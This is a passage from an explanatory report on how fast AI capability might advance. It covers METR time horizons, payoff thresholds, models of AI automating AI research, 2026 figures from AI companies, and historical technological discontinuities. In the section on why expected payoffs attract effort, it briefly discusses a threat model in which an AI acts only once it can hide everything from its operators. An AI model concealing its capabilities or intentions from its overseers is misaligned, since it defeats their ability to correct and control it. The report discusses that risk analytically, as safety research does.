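$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$ and falls during the task if $k$ is below 1. The estimated $k$ was below 1 for every AI model, typically about 0.6, and was about 0.37 for humans. With $k = 0.6$, the 50 per cent horizon is between six and seven times as long as the 80 per cent one. Opus 4.5's two horizons correspond to a $k$ of about 0.48, but its fitted $k$ was similar to other models', which puzzled Ord.

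The failure rate can seem to fall across a whole set of tasks even if it is constant within each one. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant 3 per cent risk of failure per minute and the rest a constant 0.1 per cent. The agent then has a 50 per cent horizon of about 83 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 16 minutes, roughly a fifth as long. As tasks get longer, a larger share of the successes comes from the easy half, so the overall failure rate seems to fall.

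Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proves that a curve like METR's isn't enough to distinguish it from a failure rate that really falls. The curve is even compatible with a rate that rises during each task.

Repeated attempts at the same task help show whether an agent fails by chance or because it can't do some tasks. If it succeeds half the time by luck, two attempts will both succeed a quarter of the time, but if it can always do half the tasks and never the others, two attempts will both succeed half the time. Zhao cites a finding that METR's repeated runs of a task all succeeded or all failed in 83 per cent of cases, against about 60 per cent expected from independent luck. For five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao's own analysis rejects a failure rate that stays constant or falls on average. But the analysis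 relies on assumptions that can't be checked against the data, and the result is less clear in METR's newer data. The result might also arise because human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI.

If an agent can do some tasks almost every time and others almost never, different kinds of task may each go from failure to success within a short stretch of progress, at different times. The average horizon would still grow smoothly, much as a model's loss can fall smoothly while it learns individual skills abruptly. Retrying would also help less. Three attempts raise a 50 per cent chance of success to 87.5 per cent if failure is bad luck and someone can recognise a good result, but they add nothing if the agent can't do the task.

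Time horizons at the highest levels of reliability are still very uncertain. Ord notes that two curves fitting METR's data about equally well give 99 per cent horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR estimates that measuring such a horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones. Yet some work is worth automating only if the success rate is 98 per cent or more. METR also warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

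### Payoff thresholds

AI Impacts gives a simple example of steady technical progress with a sudden payoff. Boats may improve a little every year until one can reach the next island. If the island is 100 miles away, increasing a boat's range from 99 to 101 miles makes the trip possible. Yudkowsky similarly points out that an almost critical nuclear pile existed one hour before the first critical one, but it produced little power. He also says the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, though none that "flew but 80% slower".

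Yudkowsky's example from AI is the protein-folding program AlphaFold. The first version was a forerunner of AlphaFold 2, but only the second was good enough to start replacing other ways of finding a protein's shape. He thinks AI in general faces a "social-transformation threshold" of this kind. He challenges anyone who expects smooth effects to name a company that had 95 per cent of the ideas behind Amazon and was worth a tenth as much (one of several such challenges in Yudkowsky and Christiano). But markets for online shopping and currencies tend to reward whoever gets ahead, because customers attract more customers. His cases show that near misses can earn very little in such markets, but not whether AI research works the same way.

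Jobs may have a similar threshold. Suppose a job consists of equally long tasks, AI does some of them instantly, and a person does the rest. With half the tasks automated, each worker produces twice as much. With 90 per cent automated, each produces ten times as much, and with 99 per cent, a hundred times. When AI takes over the last task, the number of workers no longer limits output. Most of the economic change would therefore come near the end, but output would already have risen a great deal before the last task was automated, provided people and machines can divide the work.

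Sometimes a machine's skill at one part of a job can't be used until the machine can do the whole job. AI Impacts gives the example of self-driving cars, which need to be safe in every respect before they can replace drivers. By then they might be far better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could improve suddenly when they became common. Navigation won't jump in the same way, because human drivers already use computers for it, but they can't use a computer's quick reactions as easily. AI Impacts doubts that such effects are often large, since new processes replace old ones all the time and large discontinuities are rare.

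### Why expected payoffs attract effort

AI Impacts has a more general reply to the argument from payoff thresholds. If people expect a large reward for reaching a certain level, they will spend more to reach it, until the extra cost uses up much of the gain.

Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second, and today's guns fire at 100. A manufacturer could charge up to a hundred times as much for a gun that passed this threshold, so it would be worth developing even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Buyers would pay much more for a much better gun, so value for money would hardly change. Bullet speed might jump, however, because the manufacturer would have a reason to go straight to 500. AI Impacts therefore expects fewer discontinuities in the things people care about directly, such as economic value, than in technical measures.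 It admits that the argument is theoretical and cites only nuclear weapons in support.

The argument holds only if companies know where the threshold is and spending more helps them reach it. Nobody knew in advance how large a language model had to be before it could add three-digit numbers, and a company that doesn't expect a reward won't spend money to reach it. If a system lacks one crucial idea, a larger budget may buy many more experiments without producing that idea.

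The argument is also weaker for AI because a company pays to develop a model once and can then run many copies, whereas every fast gun in the example is expensive. Companies might still spend nearly all the expected profit on developing the model early, so their investors would see no jump in returns. Their customers could see one, especially if competition then pushed prices down to the cost of running the model.

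Finally, the reply from AI Impacts depends on someone wanting the payoff. Yudkowsky's AI acts only once it can hide everything from its operators, and no customer is paying for it to cross that threshold. Developers might push it across by accident while improving something else, and no rising cost would offset the effect. Someone facing the faster guns also cares little whether they were good value for money. The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt sudden jumps in profit from a foreseeable advance, but a much weaker reason to doubt sudden jumps in danger.

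### Overtaking humans

Competition with humans could also create a threshold where there is no natural one. Employers have little reason to switch to AI while people do a job slightly better, but they might all switch at once when AI becomes slightly better. AI Impacts describes this as a version of the payoff-threshold argument, but finds it weak. The argument would explain why AI in particular might bring a sudden change in value, since new technology rarely overtakes anything as widespread and important as humans.

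People differ in skill, so an AI that improves steadily overtakes them one after another. It also overtakes each person gradually, because the person will be better at some tasks and the AI at others. If AI became the better choice for 5 per cent of tasks each year, the whole process would take twenty years, even though each task would switch abruptly. AI Impacts would take the threshold more seriously if the range of human ability were very narrow on some important dimension.

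The threshold is more plausible when someone must choose either a human or an AI for a whole job, or when only the best result counts. A company choosing between two bids for a contract gives nothing to the bidder whose offer is 1 per cent worse. Copying could speed up the switch, because a system that wins one contract can do the same work for many other customers if there is enough hardware. AI Impacts answers a related argument by noting that new software usually replaces slightly worse software that also had many copies. That answer works only if the slightly worse AI was already in use. If employers had preferred humans until then, the new AI would replace people, and the number of AI systems doing the job could rise very quickly from almost none.

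### Predicting the next leap

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), distinguishes overall performance, which has improved steadily, from particular abilities, which can appear unpredictably. In one of its examples, models became able to add large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. Such a jump can come from a new way of using a model, without further training. When it happens still depends on the model, since Wei and colleagues report that prompting for step-by-step reasoning beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about $10^{23}$ operations or more.

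Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are, and that it is too early to know whether newer prediction methods will help.

One approach is to measure very small success rates. A model that completes a ten-step task once in 1,000 attempts should succeed about ten times in 10,000, which is enough to tell it apart from a model that never succeeds. A developer can then estimate the success rate per step, measure how it changes with model size, and calculate when the whole task will become feasible. This works best for tasks with many similar steps. If one step is much harder than the rest, or needs something small models can't do at all, the extrapolation will fail.

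Developers can also use the training loss, which they can forecast fairly well for a larger model. If MMLU scores start to rise at a particular loss, a developer can estimate when the next model will reach it. But someone first has to find that loss, usually by testing a model that has already passed it. For an ability that no model has yet shown, developers can't tell from a forecast of the loss where the rise will begin.

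## AI that improves AI as a source of rapid gains

The discovery of a missing idea, an abrupt change during training or a payoff threshold could each cause a sudden jump in AI capability. A self-improvement loop, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, could cause rapid gains without any of these. Each improvement in the loop can be small, but they can follow each other so quickly that people experience them as a jump.

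The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) objects that the explosion may not follow, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, or research might run short of something that better AI can't supply.

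Nick Bostrom put both sides of this dispute into one relation in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

$$\text{rate of improvement} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{resistance to improvement}}$$

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving a system. At first, people supply all of it, but an AI that is good at research adds its own. Resistance, which Bostrom calls "recalcitrance", is how much effort each further gain takes.

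Bostrom suggested that resistance to improvement might be low around human level. For example, an AI that could understand text as well as a person could quickly read the whole internet. But developers have trained language models on internet text from the start, rather than waiting for human-level AI. Developers will probably have used up most easy gains of this kind before AI can do research by itself, so the case for an intelligence explosion depends mainly on optimisation power.

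### A model of the loop

Suppose the growth rate of AI ability, $A$, depends on ability itself:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^g$$

Here $k$ sets the initial speed, and $g$ is the boost that better AI gives to research minus the added difficulty of finding new ideas. If each doubling of ability multiplies research output by $2^{0.8}$ and makes the next doubling $2^{0.6}$ times as hard, $g$ is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Each doubling then takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings would take only 7.7 times as long as the first. If $g$ is −0.2, each doubling takes 15 per cent longer than the last. If $g$ is zero, growth is exponential.

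The table shows the total time for a given number of doublings when the first takes a year.

| Doublings | $g = -0.2$ | $g = 0$ | $g = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |
| 20 | 101 years | 20 years | 7.2 years |
| 30 | 424 years | 30 years | 7.6 years |

When $g$ is 0.2, the last ten doublings take less than five months, although ability crosses no threshold and the same equation holds throughout. Yearly measurements would show 3.3 doublings in the sixth year and 6.3 in the seventh. By AI Impacts' method, this increase is a discontinuity of less than a year, because progress was already fast.

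Ability can't really become infinite, so $g$ has to fall at some point. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that a program that uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. The limits of one part of a system can also restrict the gains from improving another. If two processes each take half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them, it can at most halve the total compute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", which may accelerate for a while and then stall. A spurt could still improve AI a great deal, since nobody knows how close today's software is to its limits.

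### Does each gain bring the next one sooner?

Tom Davidson's 2023 report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* presented an early detailed model of the loop. It ranked AI systems by the compute needed to train them, adjusted for better algorithms. In the model, impressive AI attracts investment and takes over part of the research, and both speed up further progress. Davidson ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. In the typical result, AI took about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. AI far beyond human ability followed within another year.

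Much of this speed arises because training an AI takes far more compute than running it, so the computers used for training can later run a huge number of copies. In a worked example, doubling the quality of AI software takes 4 million researcher-years. If the work could be divided perfectly among them, 100 million AI researchers would finish it in about two weeks. Davidson's model is now mainly of historical interest. He guessed that investors would not take serious notice of AI until about 2034, which soon looked far too late.

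In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked more narrowly whether software would improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of hardware if AI could do all AI research. They call this acceleration a software intelligence explosion, and point out that it needs no discontinuous jump in ability.

Their method compares how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. They collected estimates of how long AI software takes to double in efficiency. These ranged from 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition, and for language models they settled on about six months. If efficiency doubles more than once for each doubling of research effort, the "returns" to research are above 1. The same computers can then run enough extra AI researchers to make the next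 doubling come sooner. In the model above, the returns are 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3.

Forethought concluded that the returns are probably above 1, but other estimates are mixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) lists a central estimate of 1.2 from computer vision and one of 0.83 from computer chess. At 0.83, the loop would fizzle out.

These estimates treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into tasks. In his model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

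For AI that improves AI to produce rapid gains, its capability and efficiency both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of progress. If capability improves without efficiency, AI takes on more tasks, but the same computers still run the same number of AI researchers.

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which puts efficiency returns at 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's finding that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. He has to assume that AI research has a similar mix of short and long tasks, because nobody has published a full list of what AI researchers do.

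He then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each uncertain number from a range that covers the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95 per cent interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both | | | 49 per cent |

A self-sustaining acceleration therefore occurs in 49 per cent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of this rate differ widely. One is 3.2-fold a year, while another, which includes only improvements that help equally at every scale, is about 9 per cent a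 year.

The model leaves out some ways for AI to speed up research. Tadepalli assumes that people always keep some of the tasks, and he treats AI with better research judgement than any human as only a gain in efficiency. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments, a requirement that could make an explosion much less likely.

### Can ideas replace compute?

AI researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they try it, and trying it takes compute. If compute stays fixed, millions of AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. But they might also design better experiments, stop the unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones.

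Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If it is below 1, research has a maximum speed, no matter how many researchers there are or how clever they are. Davidson calculates these maximum speeds in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table restates his results in terms of the elasticity, assuming that compute and researchers start out equally important.

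| Elasticity of substitution | Greatest speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Estimates of the elasticity from manufacturing are around 0.7. Davidson thinks they are a poor guide to AI research because they come from cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed only about twofold, and don't cover workers who become smarter or think faster. He considers a limit below a tenfold speed-up implausible and also doubts one below thirtyfold, which suggests an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1, though this judgement rests mainly on his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help. He puts the chance of an explosion despite the bottleneck at 10 to 40 per cent, defining an explosion as a gain equal to 100,000 times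 more training compute in under a year, without new hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity directly, using data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two are probably good substitutes.

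Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. At that value, if researchers become twice as expensive relative to compute, companies use about six times as much compute per researcher. Their second model assumed that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Those experiments became more expensive as models grew. The same data then gave an elasticity of about zero, which would mean extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

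The data can't settle which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would do little harm if the real one stayed constant, but it could badly distort the second model if the real one changed over time.

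Davidson argues against the second model. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, so fewer experiments near that size were possible. If such experiments were essential, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero but weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because the number of AI researchers also grew rapidly and could have made up for the missing experiments.

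Even a mild bottleneck could stop the loop. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill consider an elasticity of 1, where there is no maximum speed, and give compute about two-thirds of the weight. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent. This cuts the returns to about a third of their earlier value, to below 1.

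Another problem is that some of the most valuable ideas, such as the transformer, help large models much more than small ones. Josephson considers it a key question whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they don't, AI researchers need large experiments to recognise a good idea and large training runs to benefit from it. Epoch AI agrees that this makes compute a bottleneck, but adds that software has progressed faster than some earlier analyses estimated, which makes an explosion more likely. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found ideas suited to large models because they expected compute to keep growing, and that they might have looked for different ones if compute had been fixed.

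Better AI can also bring in more revenue, which developers can spend on chips and data to improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in a fuller version of their model. They expect it to be slower than the software loop, and local opposition to data centres could slow it further.

### Missing skills and slow tests

AI could also speed up most of a research project and leave the rest as slow as before. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI may lack research "taste", the judgement to choose a promising question, even when it can write and run the experiments. People would then become the bottleneck. AI also improves fastest where it can easily check its own work. It is simple to test whether a program runs faster, but much harder to test whether a new design will still be useful at a hundred times the scale.

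The loop of AI improving AI could therefore speed up progress in a narrow range of tasks, such as programming and mathematics, while other abilities improved at their usual pace. The abilities needed to optimise AI systems might all fall within this range. But a model that learned to train its successors more efficiently would not learn to manage a factory as a result, especially if that required data from real factories.

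Training takes time too. If each new generation of AI needs a three-month training run, there can be at most four generations a year, however quickly AI researchers think. More efficient algorithms do shorten training, as Forethought points out, but developers can't use the same gain twice. If a new algorithm halves the compute needed, they can train an equally good model in half the time or a better one in the same time. The loop can keep accelerating only if efficiency rises fast enough to both shorten training and improve the models.

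### How strong the loop was in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop was already sustaining itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each model from many benchmarks. They assumed the returns to research are about 1 and estimated how much improvements in algorithms raise the ECI. On these figures, the loop sustains itself if each extra ECI point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

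They then estimated the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Estimates of how much AI helped engineers at that time varied and showed no clear gain, and one METR study found that it slowed experienced programmers down. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required about a ninefold increase.

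This suggests the feedback was not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the feedback even weaker. In METR's own 2026 survey, technical workers reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. But the 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the latest points may have added more than the earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

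The AI companies have published other figures, all self-reported. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though more code does not necessarily mean more progress. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than Anthropic's researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, compared with 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

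Anthropic later tried to measure automation across its whole research effort. According to Tadepalli, it divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, under human supervision, in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic made the ratings with its own models and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

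Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This is compatible with the 26 per cent figure, because even if that share took no time and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast. If the share kept growing, the speedup would increase steeply, as it does when AI takes over a job task by task, unless compute or something else limited it.

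OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so the share must have started at 1 per cent or less. In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

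In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), Alan Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the share of their research spending that goes to compute, a measure that depends less on opinions about how helpful AI is. This share should rise as AI takes over work from people. It would also rise if companies bought more compute for training, so they would need to report separately what they spend on running AI systems that do research. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on that spending.

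## How often technologies jump, and what AI's record shows

AI could jump when someone finds a missing idea or when it crosses a threshold of usefulness, but so could many other technologies. Researchers at AI Impacts therefore spent several years studying how often jumps occurred in the history of ships, bridges, bombs and other inventions.

For its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts listed likely jumps from its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, for which it had offered a bounty. For each candidate, the researchers looked for a measure with historical records, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day before and after Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They then compared each new data point with the earlier trend, measuring the difference in years of progress. This gave them 38 trends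 in about 21 areas, though their announcement of the results also gives the number of trends as 37.

The trends contained 88 discontinuities of more than ten years' progress, including 39 of more than a hundred years' progress. Most were in trends too noisy or sparse to predict. But *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once. Some caused discontinuities in several trends, and the table gives one measure for each event.

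| Event | Year | Measure | Size of jump in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | more than 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
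| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| First nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
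| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic superconductor | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. It would have been only about six years ahead of ships if it could have crossed the Atlantic, but it could fly only a few hundred feet. Aeroplanes gained speed and range over the next sixteen years. By the time one could fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so the record for crossing speed jumped by years of improvement in one day.

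Grace points out that someone could have predicted the missile's jump in a similar way. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start out extremely fast to cross an ocean. Rockets were improving more quickly than aeroplanes, and anyone following both trends could have seen that the first rocket with enough range would also break the speed record by a wide margin.

The size of the telegraph's jump depends on the length of the message. The 1858 cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, while a ship took more than a week to carry a message of any length. For a message of more than about 1,400 words, the ship was faster.

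### How common jumps are

Thirty-two per cent of the trends had at least one large, clear discontinuity. The researchers had picked cases that looked likely to be discontinuous, so the figure doesn't represent technologies in general. AI Impacts calls its results a loose upper bound. But the researchers may have missed some jumps, since they often studied only part of a trend's history.

Averaged over time, a trend had about a 0.1 per cent chance per year of a large, clear jump. At that rate, a single measure of AI progress would have about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump over ten years, and someone tracking fifty independent measures would see one about every twenty years. But these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. If the chance of a jump depends on how much progress a field makes rather than how many years pass, a field as fast as AI should see jumps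 much sooner. Grace lists the effect of the speed of progress among her unanswered questions.

The 16 trends that tracked a product feature, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. None of the three measures closest to overall value, such as the real price of books, had any, though three is a small number and value is hard to measure. AI benchmark scores are probably more like measures of product features than measures of overall value.

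The *Great Eastern*, the largest ship in the table, also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the trend it is measured against. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend that AI Impacts estimated from the sizes of British warships. But those warships were growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Measured against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early. Anyone who expects AI to improve AI faster and faster expects a curve of this kind, and would treat as normal an advance that looks like a huge jump to someone who assumed exponential growth. For ships, the curve soon failed, and nobody built one larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

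Jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace counted sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the new ceramics appeared and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. She warns that her count was quick. If the pattern is real, even a small jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

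### Nuclear weapons

People who expect AI to arrive suddenly often compare it to the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful. Fat Man, which the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by the same measure. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the jump at about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The figure is still more than 3,000 years if the earlier trend was linear, or if the researchers leave out the early data point for gunpowder.

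The jump in explosive power came mostly from the physics of nuclear weapons. According to Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, a kilogram of uranium can release about 80 million megajoules and a kilogram of TNT only 4.6, a ratio of about 17 million. Fat Man used this potential very inefficiently and still beat every chemical explosive by a factor of thousands. Inventors also couldn't start with a weak version, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. Grace contrasts this with jet-propelled cars, which first beat the land speed record by a small margin and then improved much faster.

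A reader objected that weak nuclear weapons are possible. The United States later built one with the force of only 10 tons of TNT, and a bomb made from poor-quality plutonium would fizzle. Another reader replied that even a small nuclear weapon releases far more energy per kilogram than a conventional one. This second reader said the real question was whether a weak bomb would have been easier to build in 1945, but neither of them had an answer.

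On cost, the jump disappears. AI Impacts compared what different explosives cost for the same energy, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bomb, cost of building one more | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bomb, with all costs shared among the nine built by 1946 | $111,000 |

These figures are rough. The price of a single bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot what it had cost. The figures for ordinary explosives cover only the chemicals, not the rest of the bomb. But the gap would have to be wrong by a very large factor to hide a jump like the one in energy per kilogram.

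Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that progress is usually smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements and find many small ones. Armies care more about how much a given budget can destroy than about energy per kilogram. She also sees a problem with this reading, because the cost of destroying a city may have fallen much more abruptly than the cost of the explosive. One aeroplane could deliver an atomic bomb, while an equivalent load of ordinary bombs needed a whole fleet and its crews.

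The first atomic bombs cost about as much as the explosives they replaced, possibly because the war made the government willing to pay almost anything for speed. Economists might instead explain the lack of a jump in cost by saying that people start a project as soon as it becomes worthwhile, when it is still only slightly better than the alternatives. Grace finds that the history doesn't fit this explanation, because nobody had been waiting for atomic bombs to become affordable. Physicists mostly came to believe in them from about 1939, and within a few years the United States had spent roughly 1 per cent of a year's output on them. By the time anyone understood that the bombs were possible, they were already worth pursuing on an enormous scale.

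Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about nuclear weapons in "Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky", a continuation of their debate with the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Christiano regards a jump as large as the one nuclear weapons made as the outer limit of what is plausible for AI. He notes that the project took years and tens of billions of dollars, in a country that accounted for about 35 per cent of the world's spending on munitions. He thinks that with a few more years and a few tens of billions more, the bomb would have been a significant improvement in destruction per dollar, but not an absurdly large one.

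Yudkowsky replies that some graph will always make an invention look like ordinary progress, especially if it plots destruction per dollar of a whole industry's spending. He asks whether Christiano would also dismiss the atomic bomb, which arguably did little in the war that large numbers of ordinary bombs couldn't have done.

Both of them have a point, because the right measure depends on what someone wants to know. Cost per ton helps a government decide whether to buy nuclear or conventional explosives, but it is of little use to people who want to know whether a single aeroplane can destroy their city. Energy per kilogram mattered because it allowed one aeroplane to do the work of a fleet, so it wasn't an obscure statistic chosen afterwards to create a jump. AI could likewise become cheaper smoothly and more dangerous suddenly.

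### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also studied how long computers took to cross the range of human ability at particular tasks. In chess, programs took around 50 years to go from beginner to superhuman level. In draughts, they crossed the human range in about 38 years, ending in 1994 (*Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*). In the video game StarCraft, they took about 21 years to go from beginner to high professional level (*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, 2020).

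Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range of human performance. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that programs had overtaken human beginners by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

These periods are longer than we would expect if the distance between a weak human and a brilliant one were tiny. But individuals or small teams with little hardware did most of the work on these games, and better-funded fields have moved faster. Image recognition went from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one in three years, although that is a narrower range than from beginner to champion. Brundage reports in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that programs playing Atari games were close to human level only briefly, around 2014 and 2015.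 By March 2016, their average score across games was about six times the human one.

Fast progress isn't necessarily a jump. The neural network AlexNet made a famous breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, but AI Impacts found that it was only a few years ahead of the trend. That estimate is based on just two years of earlier results.

### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Go is the best candidate for a large discontinuity in AI. When AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength", and Yudkowsky agrees.

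Brundage asked how much of AlphaGo's leap remains after accounting for hardware, data and effort. The largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips, far more than any earlier Go program had used. A version with 48 processors and one graphics chip was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. The extra hardware alone took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level. DeepMind also had a team of 15 to 20 people, while Facebook had one or two people working on a rival program that was improving quickly.

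In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play in four years, which Brundage counts as one year off. Brundage concludes that AlphaGo may have been a few years ahead of schedule, but that nobody had worked out what the schedule should be for a project of this size. He adds that if DeepMind had tried the same algorithms 10 or 20 years later, with better hardware, it might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one leap.

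Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, was about five years ahead of its competitors. He then redid the calculation with Elo ratings, which measure players by their results against each other, so that a player rated 200 points higher should score about 76 per cent. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind put AlphaZero about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the usual rate, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, so the jump was 11 years. He subtracted at least two years for faster hardware, and some more because games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences, which gave seven to nine years. He settled on "probably 10 years".

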